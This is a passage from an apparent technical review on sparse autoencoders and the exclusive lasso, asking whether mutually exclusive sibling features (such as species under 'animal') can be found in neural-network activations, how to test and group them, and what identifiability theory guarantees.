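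Heavy shrinkage probably explains the difference. As λ grows, the coefficients become so small that the residual is nearly the original response, and the fit no longer adjusts each variable for the others. In the limit, the exclusive lasso picks the variable in each group most correlated with the response, which is the method in the second row. With a moderate λ, the fit still makes that adjustment before the hard rule is applied. The comparison slightly favours the exclusive lasso, because Campbell and Allen tuned the lasso in the fourth row by taking the largest λ at which every group had an active variable, rather than by using BIC.

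In a second set of simulations, two of the five groups had two true variables and the other three had one, for a total of seven. With λ tuned by BIC and high correlation throughout, the exclusive lasso selected an average of 6.82 true variables and 6.28 false ones, compared with 6.94 and 9.38 for the lasso. The exclusive lasso therefore selected about a third fewer false variables and almost as many true ones, even though two groups broke the one-per-group pattern. Prediction error was similar, at 1.26 for the exclusive lasso and 1.30 for the lasso.

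The NMR application is also a simulation, because the true concentrations in real samples are often unknown. Campbell and Allen took reference spectra of 33 molecules and made ten shifted copies of each, which gave a dictionary of 363 columns in 33 groups. They then mixed one randomly chosen position of each molecule and added noise. After refitting, the mean squared error in the concentrations was 1.07 for the exclusive lasso, 1.16 for picking the most correlated position of each molecule, and 2.09 for the lasso. The exclusive lasso's advantage over simple picking is small compared with the spread of 0.23 they report for simple picking.

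The lasso got the concentrations wrong but had the lowest prediction error, about 40% below that of the exclusive lasso. Choosing a method by reconstruction error alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse one. The columns of this dictionary overlapped heavily, and many combinations of them could fit nearly the same signal.

Campbell and Allen also found that stability selection, which repeats the fit on subsets of the data and keeps variables that are selected often, chose too many variables. They suggest this happens because the exclusive lasso selects at least one variable from every group, so it selects a false one whenever it misses the true one. A sibling that is selected consistently across fits may therefore appear only because the method had to select something from its group.

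### What the theory guarantees

Campbell and Allen prove that the exclusive lasso's predictions approach the truth as the number of observations grows. They prove that its estimated coefficients also approach the true ones if no weighted combination of the variables comes close to canceling out. With atoms as the variables, a dictionary that has more atoms than the activation has dimensions fails this condition, because some weighted combinations of its atoms cancel exactly.

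Gregoratti and colleagues extend this to recovering the signed support, meaning which coefficients are nonzero and whether each is positive or negative. Their result is also asymptotic, and it allows the numbers of variables and groups to grow with the number of observations, under what they describe as conventional assumptions.

These theorems are hard to apply to codes. The observations in this regression are the entries of a single activation, so the network's width fixes their number. Collecting more tokens creates more regressions but doesn't add observations to any of them. Campbell and Allen also assume that every group contains a true variable, which is false for species latents on most tokens.

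### When most groups should be silent

Hyperspectral imaging is a closer test case for the species problem. Each pixel records light in many narrow bands, and its spectrum is a mixture of the spectra of the materials on the ground. A material's spectrum varies with the light, so Drumetz and colleagues give each material a bundle of possible spectra and treat the bundle as a group. The code contains the amount of each spectrum in the pixel, and these amounts can't be negative and must add up to 1.

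Drumetz and colleagues simulated an image using 20 materials with 20 variants each. Each pixel contains one to three materials, and only one variant of each, so at least 17 of the 20 groups should be inactive in any pixel and the others should have one active member each. For each penalty, they searched for the λ that gave the lowest error in the estimated amounts of the materials.

| Method | Error in material amounts | Error in variant amounts |
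|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.0103 | 0.0166 |
| Group lasso | 0.0072 | 0.0183 |
| Elitist (exclusive) lasso | 0.0158 | 0.0169 |
| Fractional penalty | 0.0064 | 0.0209 |

The elitist lasso was the worst at estimating the amount of each material, and it was no better than unpenalized least squares at finding the variant. Drumetz and colleagues attribute its errors to spurious materials, because it favours having many groups active. The constraint that amounts sum to 1 makes this worse. If one material fills the pixel, the sum of squared group totals is 1, but spreading the pixel evenly over all 20 materials reduces it to 0.05. SAE codes have no such constraint, so the problem should be milder there.

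However, the gap is suspiciously large. With λ = 0 the elitist method is identical to unpenalized least squares, so a well-tuned version should not do noticeably worse than 0.0103. The search may have skipped small values of λ, or the solver may have stopped too early. The inexact threshold formula is probably not the cause, because each step in this experiment used an effective λ of only 0.001, where the inexact and exact formulas nearly agree.

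The group lasso did better on materials because it can remove whole groups, though it tends to mix the variants within the groups it keeps. The fractional penalty, which isn't convex, raises each group's total to a power below 1 and adds up the results, which favours a few active groups. It estimated the material amounts best and the variant amounts worst.

Drumetz and colleagues also tried the penalties on an aerial image of a stadium in Houston, using 50 spectra in five bundles. The elitist lasso did separate some variants, assigning the football field to a single vegetation spectrum, but it still mixed several materials into areas that should have contained only one. The true amounts are unknown for this image, so the researchers could judge the maps only by eye.

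## Deciding which features are mutually exclusive and forming the groups

In the NMR and hyperspectral problems, the groups were known in advance, but no one has such groups for the features of a neural network. A researcher has to decide which features belong together and check that they exclude each other, preferably before training a dictionary that assumes they do.

### Why latents are poor evidence

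Counting how often an ordinary SAE's "dog" and "cat" latents fire together is an unreliable test of whether the features are mutually exclusive, because training for sparsity can make two latents exclusive even when the underlying features are not.

This happened in the toy model that Chanin and colleagues used to demonstrate absorption. The child feature never fired without its parent, but absorption kept their latents from firing together. Anyone counting joint firings of the latents would conclude that the two features exclude each other, when the child actually implies the parent.

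Features that partly overlap can also look mutually exclusive. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes a dictionary with one latent for A and another for "B except A", only one of which activates. If A is "dog" and B is "pet", the two latents look like exclusive siblings even though most dogs are pets. Zhang and colleagues point out that sparsity favours this separation whenever a broad latent splits, since an input in the overlap would otherwise activate several latents. They also describe "rank interference" in SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients, where a latent with a positive score stays off because other latents score higher. A cat latent could be inactive on a token about a dog and a cat for this reason alone.

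Some SAEs keep only the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) solves this by giving each latent a fixed threshold, set on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did before. Fixed thresholds make the counts reproducible, but they can't remove exclusivity produced during training.

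Low overlap may also be due to chance. *Tree SAE*, which assigns each child latent to a parent latent, reports that children of the same parent co-activate less than 3% of the time, and takes this as a sign that they cover different cases. If that rate is a share of the tokens on which the parent fires, two children that fire independently on 15% of those tokens each would overlap on about 2%.

### Measuring siblings with probes

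A supervised probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations of labelled tokens, is a better tool. Chanin and colleagues found that none of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set for Google's Gemma 2 models, matched such probes at detecting a token's first letter. A probe also has no sparsity penalty, so training doesn't penalize it for firing alongside a sibling if a token can have both labels.

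For the species features, the test would go as follows:

1. Collect tokens about animals and label each with every species its context makes relevant, allowing several labels or none.
2. Train a separate yes-or-no probe for each species at the layer of interest, and fix its threshold on held-out tokens.
3. On new tokens where the parent is active, count how often each probe fires and how often each pair fires together.
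4. Compare each joint count with n·p₁·p₂, the number expected if the siblings were independent. Here n is the number of parent tokens, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of them on which each sibling fires.

Exclusivity is easy to build into the probes by accident. A single classifier that picks the most likely species makes the species compete, much like a hard top-1 rule. Labelling each token by its word alone has a similar effect, because every "cat" token becomes a negative example for "dog", and the dog probe learns to respond negatively to whatever cat tokens have in common. The training tokens therefore need to include some that are about both animals.

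Probe errors matter more than usual here because joint firings are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 parent tokens are about dogs, 500 are about cats and none are about both. If each probe finds all of its own tokens but also fires on 1% of the others, the two will fire together about 11 times. Somebody should read the joint cases, which are usually few enough to check by hand.

### How many tokens the test needs

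Two independent features that each fire on 1 token in 10,000 should fire together on 1 token in 100 million. In a million tokens, they would fire together 0.01 times on average, so the count will almost certainly be zero whether or not the features exclude each other. But among 10,000 tokens where the parent fires, two independent siblings that each fire on 5% of them should fire together about 25 times, so a count of zero would be strong evidence against independence.

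Zero becomes surprising once the expected count reaches about 3, because the chance of seeing no joint firings is then 5%.

| Share of parent tokens, each sibling | Expected joint firings in 10,000 parent tokens | Parent tokens needed to expect 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 25 | 1,200 |
| 5% and 1% | 5 | 6,000 |
| 1% and 1% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 0.01 | 3,000,000 |

These numbers apply to one pair. Fifty species make 1,225 pairs. If all the pairs were independent and each had an expected count of 3 joint firings, about 61 would show none by chance, so a large group needs more tokens or a stricter standard.

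An upper limit on the joint rate is also worth reporting. If two siblings never fire together in 10,000 parent tokens, their true joint rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.25% expected if they fired independently at 5% each.

The test has to be conditional on the parent, and sample size is only part of the reason. Suppose 1% of all tokens are about animals, and the dog and cat features each fire on 5% of those. A million tokens then contain 10,000 animal tokens, and each feature fires on 500 of them. If the two fire together 3 times, that is 12 times the 0.25 joint firings expected under independence across all tokens, so they seem positively associated. Among the animal tokens, 25 joint firings would be expected under independence, so the two are strongly negatively associated there. The comparison across all tokens mostly reflects that both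 features are about animals.

All of this arithmetic treats tokens as independent samples, which they aren't. An article about dogs mentions dogs repeatedly, so 10,000 tokens from 50 articles provide much less evidence than 10,000 tokens from 5,000 articles. Taking one token per document reduces the effect of this repetition. Topics also lower the joint count, because an article about dogs may never mention cats. Dog and cat could then rarely occur together in this text even if the network can represent both at once. To test whether it can, the researcher can run the probes on sentences written to contain both animals.

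### Exclusivity does not pick out siblings

Rare features that are unrelated almost never fire together, just like siblings. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, the "dog" latent may have only a handful of real siblings but thousands of unrelated latents, such as "French tax law", that it almost never fires with. An algorithm that groups latents by how seldom they fire together can easily fill a group with unrelated concepts that still look mutually exclusive.

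Requiring a common parent narrows the choice, but finding the parent is hard too. The usual criterion is activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the proposed parent also fires. Two examples in *Tree SAE* show why high coverage is not sufficient. In the first, a latent with no recognizable meaning fires on 20% of tokens, yet has perfect coverage of most of the rarer interpretable latents. If it fired independently of them, its coverage would be only about 20%, though the architecture may explain some of the difference because it keeps a child silent unless its assigned parent fires. In the second, coverage correctly assigns a "Monday" latent as a child of a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning", but it also assigns one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent is only weakly active.

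*Tree SAE* adds a reconstruction condition to remove such pairs. A probe finds the direction of the child concept, and both the parent and child atoms have to point towards it. The political latent fails because the time atom aligns poorly with the political concept. The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself. A latent that fires on "Mon" and "Poly" seems to represent numerical prefixes, but it aligns with the Monday direction better than the time latent does.

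In the animal example, the reconstruction condition would also fail to detect absorption. Suppose the probe finds the full dog direction, 0.8·p + 0.6·r_dog. The score is the smaller of the two atoms' cosines with this direction, which is 0.6 for p and r_dog. When the dog atom has absorbed the parent, the score rises to 0.8. Coverage detects absorption because the absorbed parent latent does not fire on any dog token, so its coverage is zero.

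### When siblings appear together

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify exclusive siblings in their benchmark by noting that a single entity can't be both a dog and a bird. But a single activation may contain information about more than one entity. In "the dog chased the cat", attention can add information about the dog to the activation at "cat", since later computation may depend on which animal did the chasing. The network may represent the earlier animal along a different direction, in which case the species features could still be exclusive. Exclusivity is probably most reliable in early layers, before attention has mixed in much context, so a result from one layer may not hold at another.

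Ambiguous words are another exception. "Buffalo" can mean an American bison or a water buffalo, and the network may keep both readings active until the context makes the meaning clear. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026), which uses SAE latents in place of words in a search system, finds different latents for different meanings of "bank". It also finds several latents for the same meaning, which could well fire together. Hybrids are a more direct exception. A mule is half horse and half donkey, so there is no reason to expect only one of those features to be active.

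Mixtures within a group may be common. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the image model DINOv2 and proposes the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which each activation is a sum of contributions from a few active groups, and each contribution is a weighted average of landmark points called archetypes. Attention layers produce outputs of the same form. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different tokens, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Under this hypothesis, an image patch could be 0.6 rabbit and 0.4 hare within the animal group, plus a mixture of colours from another group.

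If this is right, the rule should be that the amounts in an active group sum to 1, not that at most one feature is active. The exclusive lasso's penalty depends only on the group's total, so it does not favour a pure rabbit over a mixture. Shrinkage can still remove the smaller part. With perpendicular archetypes, the hare component disappears once λ reaches 2. A hard top-1 rule always removes the smaller part, which here leaves about 31% of the group's squared length unexplained.

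The evidence for the hypothesis is still thin, and Fel and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They show that a straight line between two patch activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through nearest neighbours stays close to it. But a path through real data points would stay close for almost any curved or clustered shape. They also find that about 10 archetypes per image reconstruct the patches as well as their SAE does. That comparison is uneven if the archetypes are fitted to each image, since the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. The archetypes also form clusters that tend to be active together, which fits the hypothesis, but mutually exclusive siblings would not be active together.

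They also prove that, under the hypothesis, activations from a single layer generally don't determine the groups, because different collections of groups can produce the same set of activations. They suggest that attention weights and earlier layers may help choose between these collections.

### Where groups can come from

A lexical taxonomy lists words under the broader kinds they belong to, such as "dog" under "animal". It is the easiest source to defend because it doesn't depend on the SAE. But it can list both "mammal" and "pet" under "animal", and many animals are both, so its siblings still need testing. The concepts also have to be matched to latents, often not one to one. A word in context usually has only one part of speech, but *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds that every category relies on several latents, and the number varies between categories.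 If all of these latents formed one group, two noun latents would incur the extra penalty for firing together on an ordinary noun.

Clustering atoms by direction needs no labels, but similar directions are a poor sign of exclusivity. Fel and colleagues compared how similar atoms are with how often they are active together and found a positive correlation of only 0.28. Similar atoms are therefore slightly more likely to be active together, though they suspect that the reconstruction method produces part of this correlation. Some pairs that seem mutually exclusive, such as vertical and horizontal lines or white and black shirts, have almost opposite atoms, so clustering by cosine similarity would place them far apart.

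Clustering by cosine similarity has the same difficulty in the animal example. The correct species atoms are perpendicular, so the dog atom is no closer to the cat atom than to an unrelated one. If both species atoms have absorbed the parent, their cosine is 0.64 and clustering finds them easily, so the method works best when the dictionary has already learned the wrong atoms. Clustering by joint activity instead finds what Zhang and colleagues call feature families, whose members tend to fire together and therefore suit a group lasso better than an exclusive one.

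Groups can also form during training. *Tree SAE* starts with an assignment of children to parents and periodically reassigns child latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, moving them to parents with a large accumulated training loss relative to their number of children. This rule puts latents where they will be useful for reconstruction, without checking whether the new siblings are related. The rest of the training objective does encourage parent and child to describe the same concept. Tree SAEs produce more pairs that meet both conditions than the other SAEs in the comparison, though some pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

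Huang and Liu propose random groups for cases where no grouping is available. They want to spread the variables that matter evenly over the groups, and they prove that this happens with high probability if the number of such variables is at least on the order of m·log m for m groups. Each group will then typically contain several variables that matter, but sibling groups are supposed to have at most one active member. Random groups are therefore more useful as a control for a claimed benefit of exclusivity than as a way to form sibling groups.

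For a first experiment, the safest approach is probably to take sibling features from a taxonomy, test them with probes, and form small groups from only those that pass. Every other latent can have its own group, with an l1 term so that it can switch off completely.

### What a wrong group does

Suppose a group contains "dog" and "pet", which often occur together, and their atoms are perpendicular. If both have a correlation of 1 with the activation and λ is 1, each gets a coefficient of 0.33, compared with 0.5 if they were in separate groups. If the correlation for "pet" is only 0.4, its coefficient is zero, compared with 0.2 in a group of its own, so the code lacks a feature that the activation contains.

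The damage can be worse when the dictionary is being learned, because the atoms can change to avoid the penalty. Two unit coefficients in the same group incur a penalty of 4. A single atom pointing halfway between "dog" and "pet" reconstructs the same activation with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of 2. If the features were in separate groups, the penalty would be 2 either way, so the wrong group creates a reason to merge them that the right grouping would not. (The l1 penalty always favours merging here, at 1.41 against 2.)

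SAEs already have difficulty recovering features that co-occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) traces high co-occurrence to mixtures of concepts and to strongly correlated concepts. In its synthetic experiments, an SAE clearly recovered the features only when co-occurrence stayed below a threshold. Putting co-occurring features in one group adds a second obstacle, because the exclusive lasso penalizes features in the same group for being active together.

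A hard top-1 rule would often delete real features if the groups were chosen carelessly. Activations in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard benchmark have 34 active features on average. If a researcher divided the features at random into 1,000 equal groups, an activation with that many active features would have at least two in the same group about 43% of the time. Training can reduce the resulting error by tilting the surviving atom towards the deleted feature, so that the "dog" atom includes some of "pet". A researcher can still discover that the group was wrong by probing the original activations, but not by examining the codes.

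## What mutual exclusivity in the data does and does not determine

Mutual exclusivity may not be enough to recover the features, even if the groups are correct, the siblings exclude each other and the activations contain no noise. If exactly one sibling accompanies the parent on every token and the strengths never change, almost any parent direction would fit the data. Changes in relative strength can determine the parent's direction, and so can tokens that break the exactly-one pattern.

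### The shift ambiguity

As in the earlier animal example without parent-only tokens, adding any vector v to the parent's part q and subtracting it from every species part c_i leaves the activations unchanged. Both versions use one parent atom and one child atom, so both have the same number of active latents. The data determine each sum q + c_i, which is the activation x_i, and each difference between siblings, such as c_dog − c_cat = x_dog − x_cat, but not q or any c_i separately.

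The same redundancy occurs in regression with dummy variables, which are columns of zeros and ones that record each observation's category. Suppose a model predicts an animal's weight as a constant plus a coefficient for its species. If every animal belongs to exactly one listed species, adding 5 to the constant and subtracting 5 from every species coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. The usual solutions are to drop one species' coefficient, so that the constant is the predicted weight for that species, or to make the coefficients sum to zero, so that the constant is the average of the species' predicted weights.

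Neither convention recovers the parent feature p. Dropping cat gives an "animal" atom equal to the cat activation and a dog atom that points along r_dog − r_cat. Making the species parts sum to zero gives a parent of p + 0.25·(r_dog + r_cat + r_horse), which mixes some of every species into "animal". This is acceptable in regression because users mostly care about differences between categories, which are the same under every convention. For the same reason, a researcher can turn "dog" into "cat" in an activation under either convention, but measuring or removing "animal" requires the parent feature itself.

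Requiring perpendicular atoms doesn't remove the ambiguity either. With three species, the direction 0.68·p + 0.42·(r_dog + r_cat + r_horse) can also serve as the parent, even though its cosine with p is only 0.68. The three species parts that remain have length 0.75 and are perpendicular to it and to each other. The ambiguity shrinks as the number of siblings grows. With 50 perpendicular species, the worst alternative of this kind has a cosine of 0.98 with p, and the plain average of the species activations has a cosine of 0.99. These figures may not hold for real siblings, which may not be perpendicular.

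The shift cancels only because exactly one sibling is active. With m active siblings, the same dictionary change would alter the activation by (1 − m)v, so we can detect the change on tokens with no active sibling or with two.

The problem can also arise without a parent. If every token has exactly one active species feature and one active colour feature, both at fixed strengths, any vector v can be moved from the species atoms to the colour atoms in the same way. This doesn't happen when the groups are sometimes inactive, as most would be in a language model.

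### Where two planes meet

With p, r_dog and r_cat as the coordinate axes, a dog token is (a, b, 0) and a cat token is (a, 0, b), where a is the parent's strength and b is the child's. If a and b vary independently from token to token, the dog tokens fill part of the plane spanned by p and r_dog, and the cat tokens fill part of the plane spanned by p and r_cat. These planes meet only along p, the parent direction.

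Two tokens per species are enough if someone has labelled them. The dog tokens (1, 0.75, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0) fix the dog plane, and the cat tokens (1, 0, 0.75) and (2, 0, 0.5) fix the cat plane. No token has to show the parent alone, though tokens that do are more convenient because they lie directly on the parent's line.

Full independence isn't necessary, but the ratio between the two strengths has to change.

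| Strengths within each species | Shape of one species' tokens | Parent direction, given two species |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | A point | Open |
| Child proportional to parent | A ray | Open |
| Only the parent varies | Part of a line parallel to p | Fixed |
| Only the child varies | Part of a line that passes through p | Fixed |
| Both vary independently | Part of a plane | Fixed |

In the proportional case, a dog token's activation is a·(p + 0.75·r_dog). Stronger activations are scaled-up copies of weaker ones, so they add no information about how to divide the activation between parent and child. Variation in overall activation size is therefore not evidence that the parent is identifiable.

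A small change in the ratio is enough in theory but not in practice. If the child's strength on dog tokens is always between 0.7 and 0.8 times the parent's, these tokens cover less than 4 degrees of the dog plane, and the parent direction lies 35 degrees beyond them. When noise pushes the measured direction at either end of this range out of the plane, extending the plane to the parent magnifies the error nine or ten times.

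The argument also holds only if the number of atoms is limited. With four atoms instead of three, the dog tokens could use p − 0.1·r_dog and r_dog, while the cat tokens used p − 0.1·r_cat and r_cat. Every reconstruction would be exact, with two non-negative coefficients per token, but no atom would represent "animal" in general. For 50 species, this dictionary needs 100 atoms, while a dictionary with a shared parent atom needs 51.

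### Why the child stays partly open

The two planes fix the parent but not the children. Any direction in the dog plane other than p can serve as the dog atom, because it spans the same plane together with p. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as an identity. For a child that fires only when its parent does,

a·p + b·r = (a + λb)·p + b·(r − λp)

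With λ = 1, the dog token (1, 0.75, 0) has a parent coefficient of 1.75, and its child atom points along r_dog − p. The coefficients stay non-negative, and both latents fire on the same tokens as before.

If codes must be non-negative, the child atom can always tilt away from the parent like this. A tilt towards the parent, the kind behind feature absorption, is exact only up to a limit set by the parent's lowest strength relative to the child. If the child can be arbitrarily strong compared with the parent, no tilt towards the parent is exact. Peng and colleagues' λ is positive because they allow children to be stronger than their parents.

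An additional assumption, such as requiring child and parent to be perpendicular, can remove the remaining freedom, or a penalty on the code can select one of the equivalent dictionaries. The child's exact direction then depends partly on the chosen assumption or penalty, so a measured cosine between parent and child isn't a finding about the network.

Peng and colleagues model this kind of data as many families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active at a time and a well-explored range of parent and child strengths. They prove that, if a family is common enough, a dictionary recovers when the parent and each child fire, provided the dictionary has enough atoms, suitable sparsity and a reconstruction error close to the best possible. Their theorem for data without hierarchy also guarantees recovery of the atoms' directions, but the hierarchical version does not, as one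 would expect from the identity.

Their experiments suggest that a suitable sparsity level is nearly necessary. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings and looked for latents that detect known hierarchies, including species and word prefixes. Prefixes are a nearly perfect exactly-one case, because a word that starts with "a" has only one second letter. In the SAE with 512 latents, the latent for "a" fired on 96% of the inputs starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of these inputs, while another latent, whose atom mixed the "ab" and "a" directions, fired on 87%.

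Detection of the parent prefix "a" dipped in smaller SAEs and improved again in larger ones, which also had more active latents per input. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs the same number of active latents. The mutual exclusivity of the second letters had not prevented the loss of the parent.

### Two active siblings out of four

Without a parent, exclusive siblings are easy to identify. If each token contains only one atom, it lies on that atom's line. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2018) plots such data for two atoms with a cosine of 0.7, and all the points fall on two lines. A learner that allows only one active atom per token has to place its atoms on those lines, however close together they are.

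Allowing two active siblings can destroy this uniqueness. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, start with four perpendicular atoms A₁ to A₄ of length one. Each token contains exactly two of them, every pair is equally likely, and each coefficient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They then define a second dictionary:

B₁ = ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)
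B₂ = ½(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄)
B₃ = ½(A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + A₄)
B₄ = ½(A₁ − A₂ + A₃ − A₄)

These atoms are also perpendicular and have length one. Adding B₁ and B₂ gives A₁ + A₂, and subtracting B₂ from B₁ gives A₃ + A₄. All 24 possible tokens match up like this, each with equal probability and two active atoms in either dictionary, so the dictionaries can't be told apart even with more data. The same construction works in many separate blocks of four at once, so the number of indistinguishable dictionaries grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

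Requiring non-negative coefficients, as SAEs usually do, does not alone restore uniqueness. It rules out this second dictionary, because A₃ + A₄ needs a coefficient of −1 on B₂, but another dictionary works with every coefficient equal to +1. Let B_i now be ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) − A_i. Then B₁ + B₂ equals A₃ + A₄, B₁ + B₃ equals A₂ + A₄, and so on for the other pairs. These atoms are also perpendicular and of length one.

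Varying the two strengths independently breaks both constructions. In the non-negative construction, a token a·A₁ + b·A₂ has coefficients (b − a)/2, (a − b)/2, (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 on the B's. All four are nonzero unless a = b, when only the last two are. As with a parent and child, the ratio of the strengths has to vary.

Near-equal strengths leave some ambiguity in practice. With a = 1 and b = 1.1, the two extra coefficients are only 0.05 in size, and dropping them loses about 0.2% of the token's squared length, which a trained SAE could easily treat as noise.

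### What the identifiability theorems require

Published theorems on dictionary identification mostly exclude a parent with children. The clearest case is the theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, which assumes non-negative codes and five further conditions:

- Each token contains at most a fixed number of features.
- A feature's average coefficient, when it is present, is not close to zero.
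- Among the tokens with any one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Each code has a Euclidean length of one and the features have comparable lengths, which mostly fixes the scale.

The theorem then identifies the features up to order, scale, small errors and splitting. Splitting means that another dictionary may replace one feature with several atoms that combine to give its direction.

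Siblings alone meet the co-occurrence condition perfectly, because they never appear together. A parent and child violate it as badly as possible, because every dog token contains "animal". The share is therefore 1, whereas the limit for 10,000 features is well below 0.01. The absorbed dictionary doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because its species atoms, though they never fire together, are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.64 in the animal example. The theorem therefore doesn't favour either dictionary.

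Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, give a condition closer to the plane argument. They take a dictionary of r linearly independent atoms with at most k active in each token, and consider the subspaces spanned by all the atoms except one. The dictionary is unique if each of these subspaces contains at least

⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding down, and any r − 1 of those tokens are linearly independent. When k = 1, one token per atom is enough, so this theorem also finds exclusive siblings without a parent easy to identify.

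For a parent with dog and cat as its only children, r = 3 and k = 2, and each of the three planes needs four tokens, no two of them parallel. Three per plane aren't always enough, because Cohen and Gillis construct nine tokens, three on each plane, that two different dictionaries fit equally well. Random data essentially never has this ambiguity. A refined version of their theorem requires four tokens on one plane, three on the next and two on the last, if the tokens counted for each later plane lie off the earlier planes.

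Four dog tokens and three cat tokens therefore fix the dog and cat planes, and with them the parent, even if the tokens are unlabelled. The remaining plane contains r_dog and r_cat but not p. A token in that plane would need a child without its parent, which the hierarchy forbids, so the theorem's condition fails. Each child atom lies where this third plane cuts its species' plane, and no token fixes the third plane, so the child atoms remain free within their species' planes.

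With three species, the counting condition fails even where there are data. The subspace that leaves out horse would need five tokens, any three of them independent, but three dog tokens never are, because they share a plane. The parent is still identifiable. Four atoms form only six pairs, so if each token uses at most two atoms, seven non-parallel dog tokens must include two that use the same pair. That pair spans the dog plane, and the same reasoning applies to the other species. Because the counting condition is only sufficient, failing it doesn't prove that a dictionary is ambiguous. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because it assumes no noise and no more atoms than dimensions.

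Non-negative coefficients are often difficult to fit into such theorems, but Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) include them in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*. They assume, among other things, that when any one coefficient is zero, no fixed weighted sum of the others is always zero. They note that a coefficient that is never zero makes the problem ill-conditioned, which rules out a parent present on every token. A parent that is sometimes absent violates the assumption, because its children are then absent too and any weighted sum of them is zero. Siblings without a parent can satisfy it.

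Peng and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem that compares dictionaries of different sizes on data without noise. It shows that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms at once. But the theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur with well-spread strengths, where K is the largest number active at once. Exclusive siblings violate this requirement if K is at least 2, because features such as dog and cat never occur on the same token.

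### A precedent in separating speakers

In *Blind Separation of Speech Mixtures via Time-Frequency Masking*, Yilmaz and Rickard (2004) use a one-active rule to separate the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. They divide the recording into small cells, each covering a short time and a narrow band of frequencies, and assume that at most one speaker is active in each cell, which they call W-disjoint orthogonality. Speech approximately satisfies this condition because the energy of different voices falls mostly in different cells.

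Their method uses two microphones. If only one speaker contributes to a cell, the ratio between the two signals there depends on the differences in loudness and arrival time of that speaker's voice at the two microphones. Cells from the same speaker give similar ratios, so a histogram of the ratios has one peak per speaker. The method assigns each cell to the nearest peak and reconstructs each voice from the cells assigned to it.

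The ratio corresponds to an atom's direction, and each peak to a line of tokens. Two microphones can separate more than two speakers, so the one-active rule can identify more sources than there are measurements. This is encouraging for SAEs, which usually have more atoms than dimensions.

This precedent has no parent feature, however. A steady hum in every cell would act like one, because each ratio would reflect both the hum and a speaker. If the hum and each speaker always kept the same proportions, the histogram could still have a separate peak for each speaker, but no peak would be at its speaker's own ratio.

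### Frequent single siblings without strict exclusivity

Strict exclusivity may contribute little to identifying the feature directions. Tokens with dog and no other sibling determine the dog plane, even if the data also contains tokens with both dog and cat. If dog and cat each appear without other siblings often enough, at varying relative strengths, their directions should be as identifiable as if the two never co-occurred.

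The evidence mostly supports this objection. Speech separation works even though voices sometimes overlap. Wu and Yu also plot data in which each of their two atoms is active independently with probability 0.2, so 32% of the points contain exactly one atom and 4% contain both. The points that contain both lie off the two lines, but the true dictionary is still a local minimum of their l1 objective. Neither case includes a parent, and Wu and Yu allow coefficients of either sign.

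Occasional joint tokens can provide information that strict exclusivity removes. At fixed strengths, dog is (1, 0.75, 0), cat is (1, 0, 0.75), and a token with both is (1, 0.75, 0.75). Adding the dog and cat tokens and subtracting the joint one gives (1, 0, 0), which is the parent. This works only if the parent contributes once to the joint token. If a mention of two animals doubled the "animal" component, the joint token would be the sum of the other two and would add no information about the parent.

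In Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's semirandom model, some samples contain random combinations of atoms, and an adversary chooses the combinations in the rest. For activations with n dimensions, on the order of n² random samples are enough to make the dictionary unique, even if the adversary's samples outnumber them many times over. But random combinations would include "dog" with "cat", which strict exclusivity rules out, and "dog" without "animal", which the hierarchy rules out. The result therefore supports allowing siblings to co-occur, but it doesn't solve the problem that a child never appears without its parent.

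Strict exclusivity can still make the right dictionary easier to find. With 50 species, an animal token has 50 possible patterns of one active sibling, and allowing pairs as well raises the number to 1,275. Strict exclusivity also rules out an atom for a combination such as "dog and cat", which a sparse learner might otherwise adopt if the two often appeared together. This helps the search for a dictionary when data are noisy and training is imperfect, but it doesn't change what the data determine. For identification, measuring how much the ratio of child to parent strength varies on single-sibling tokens is more informative than confirming that no token has more than one active sibling.

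## Which dictionary each penalty prefers

When several dictionaries fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the penalty. A penalty "prefers" the dictionary for which its average value over all tokens is lower. The values below come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. The calculations assume that every dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly, every atom has length one, and there is no noise. Unless stated otherwise, features are perpendicular, have a strength of 1 and occur equally often.

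These penalty values apply to training with a small λ, where the penalty only decides between dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well. A larger λ also trades some reconstruction accuracy for a lower penalty. With any λ, training can stop before it reaches the dictionary with the lowest penalty.

### Turning the sibling axes

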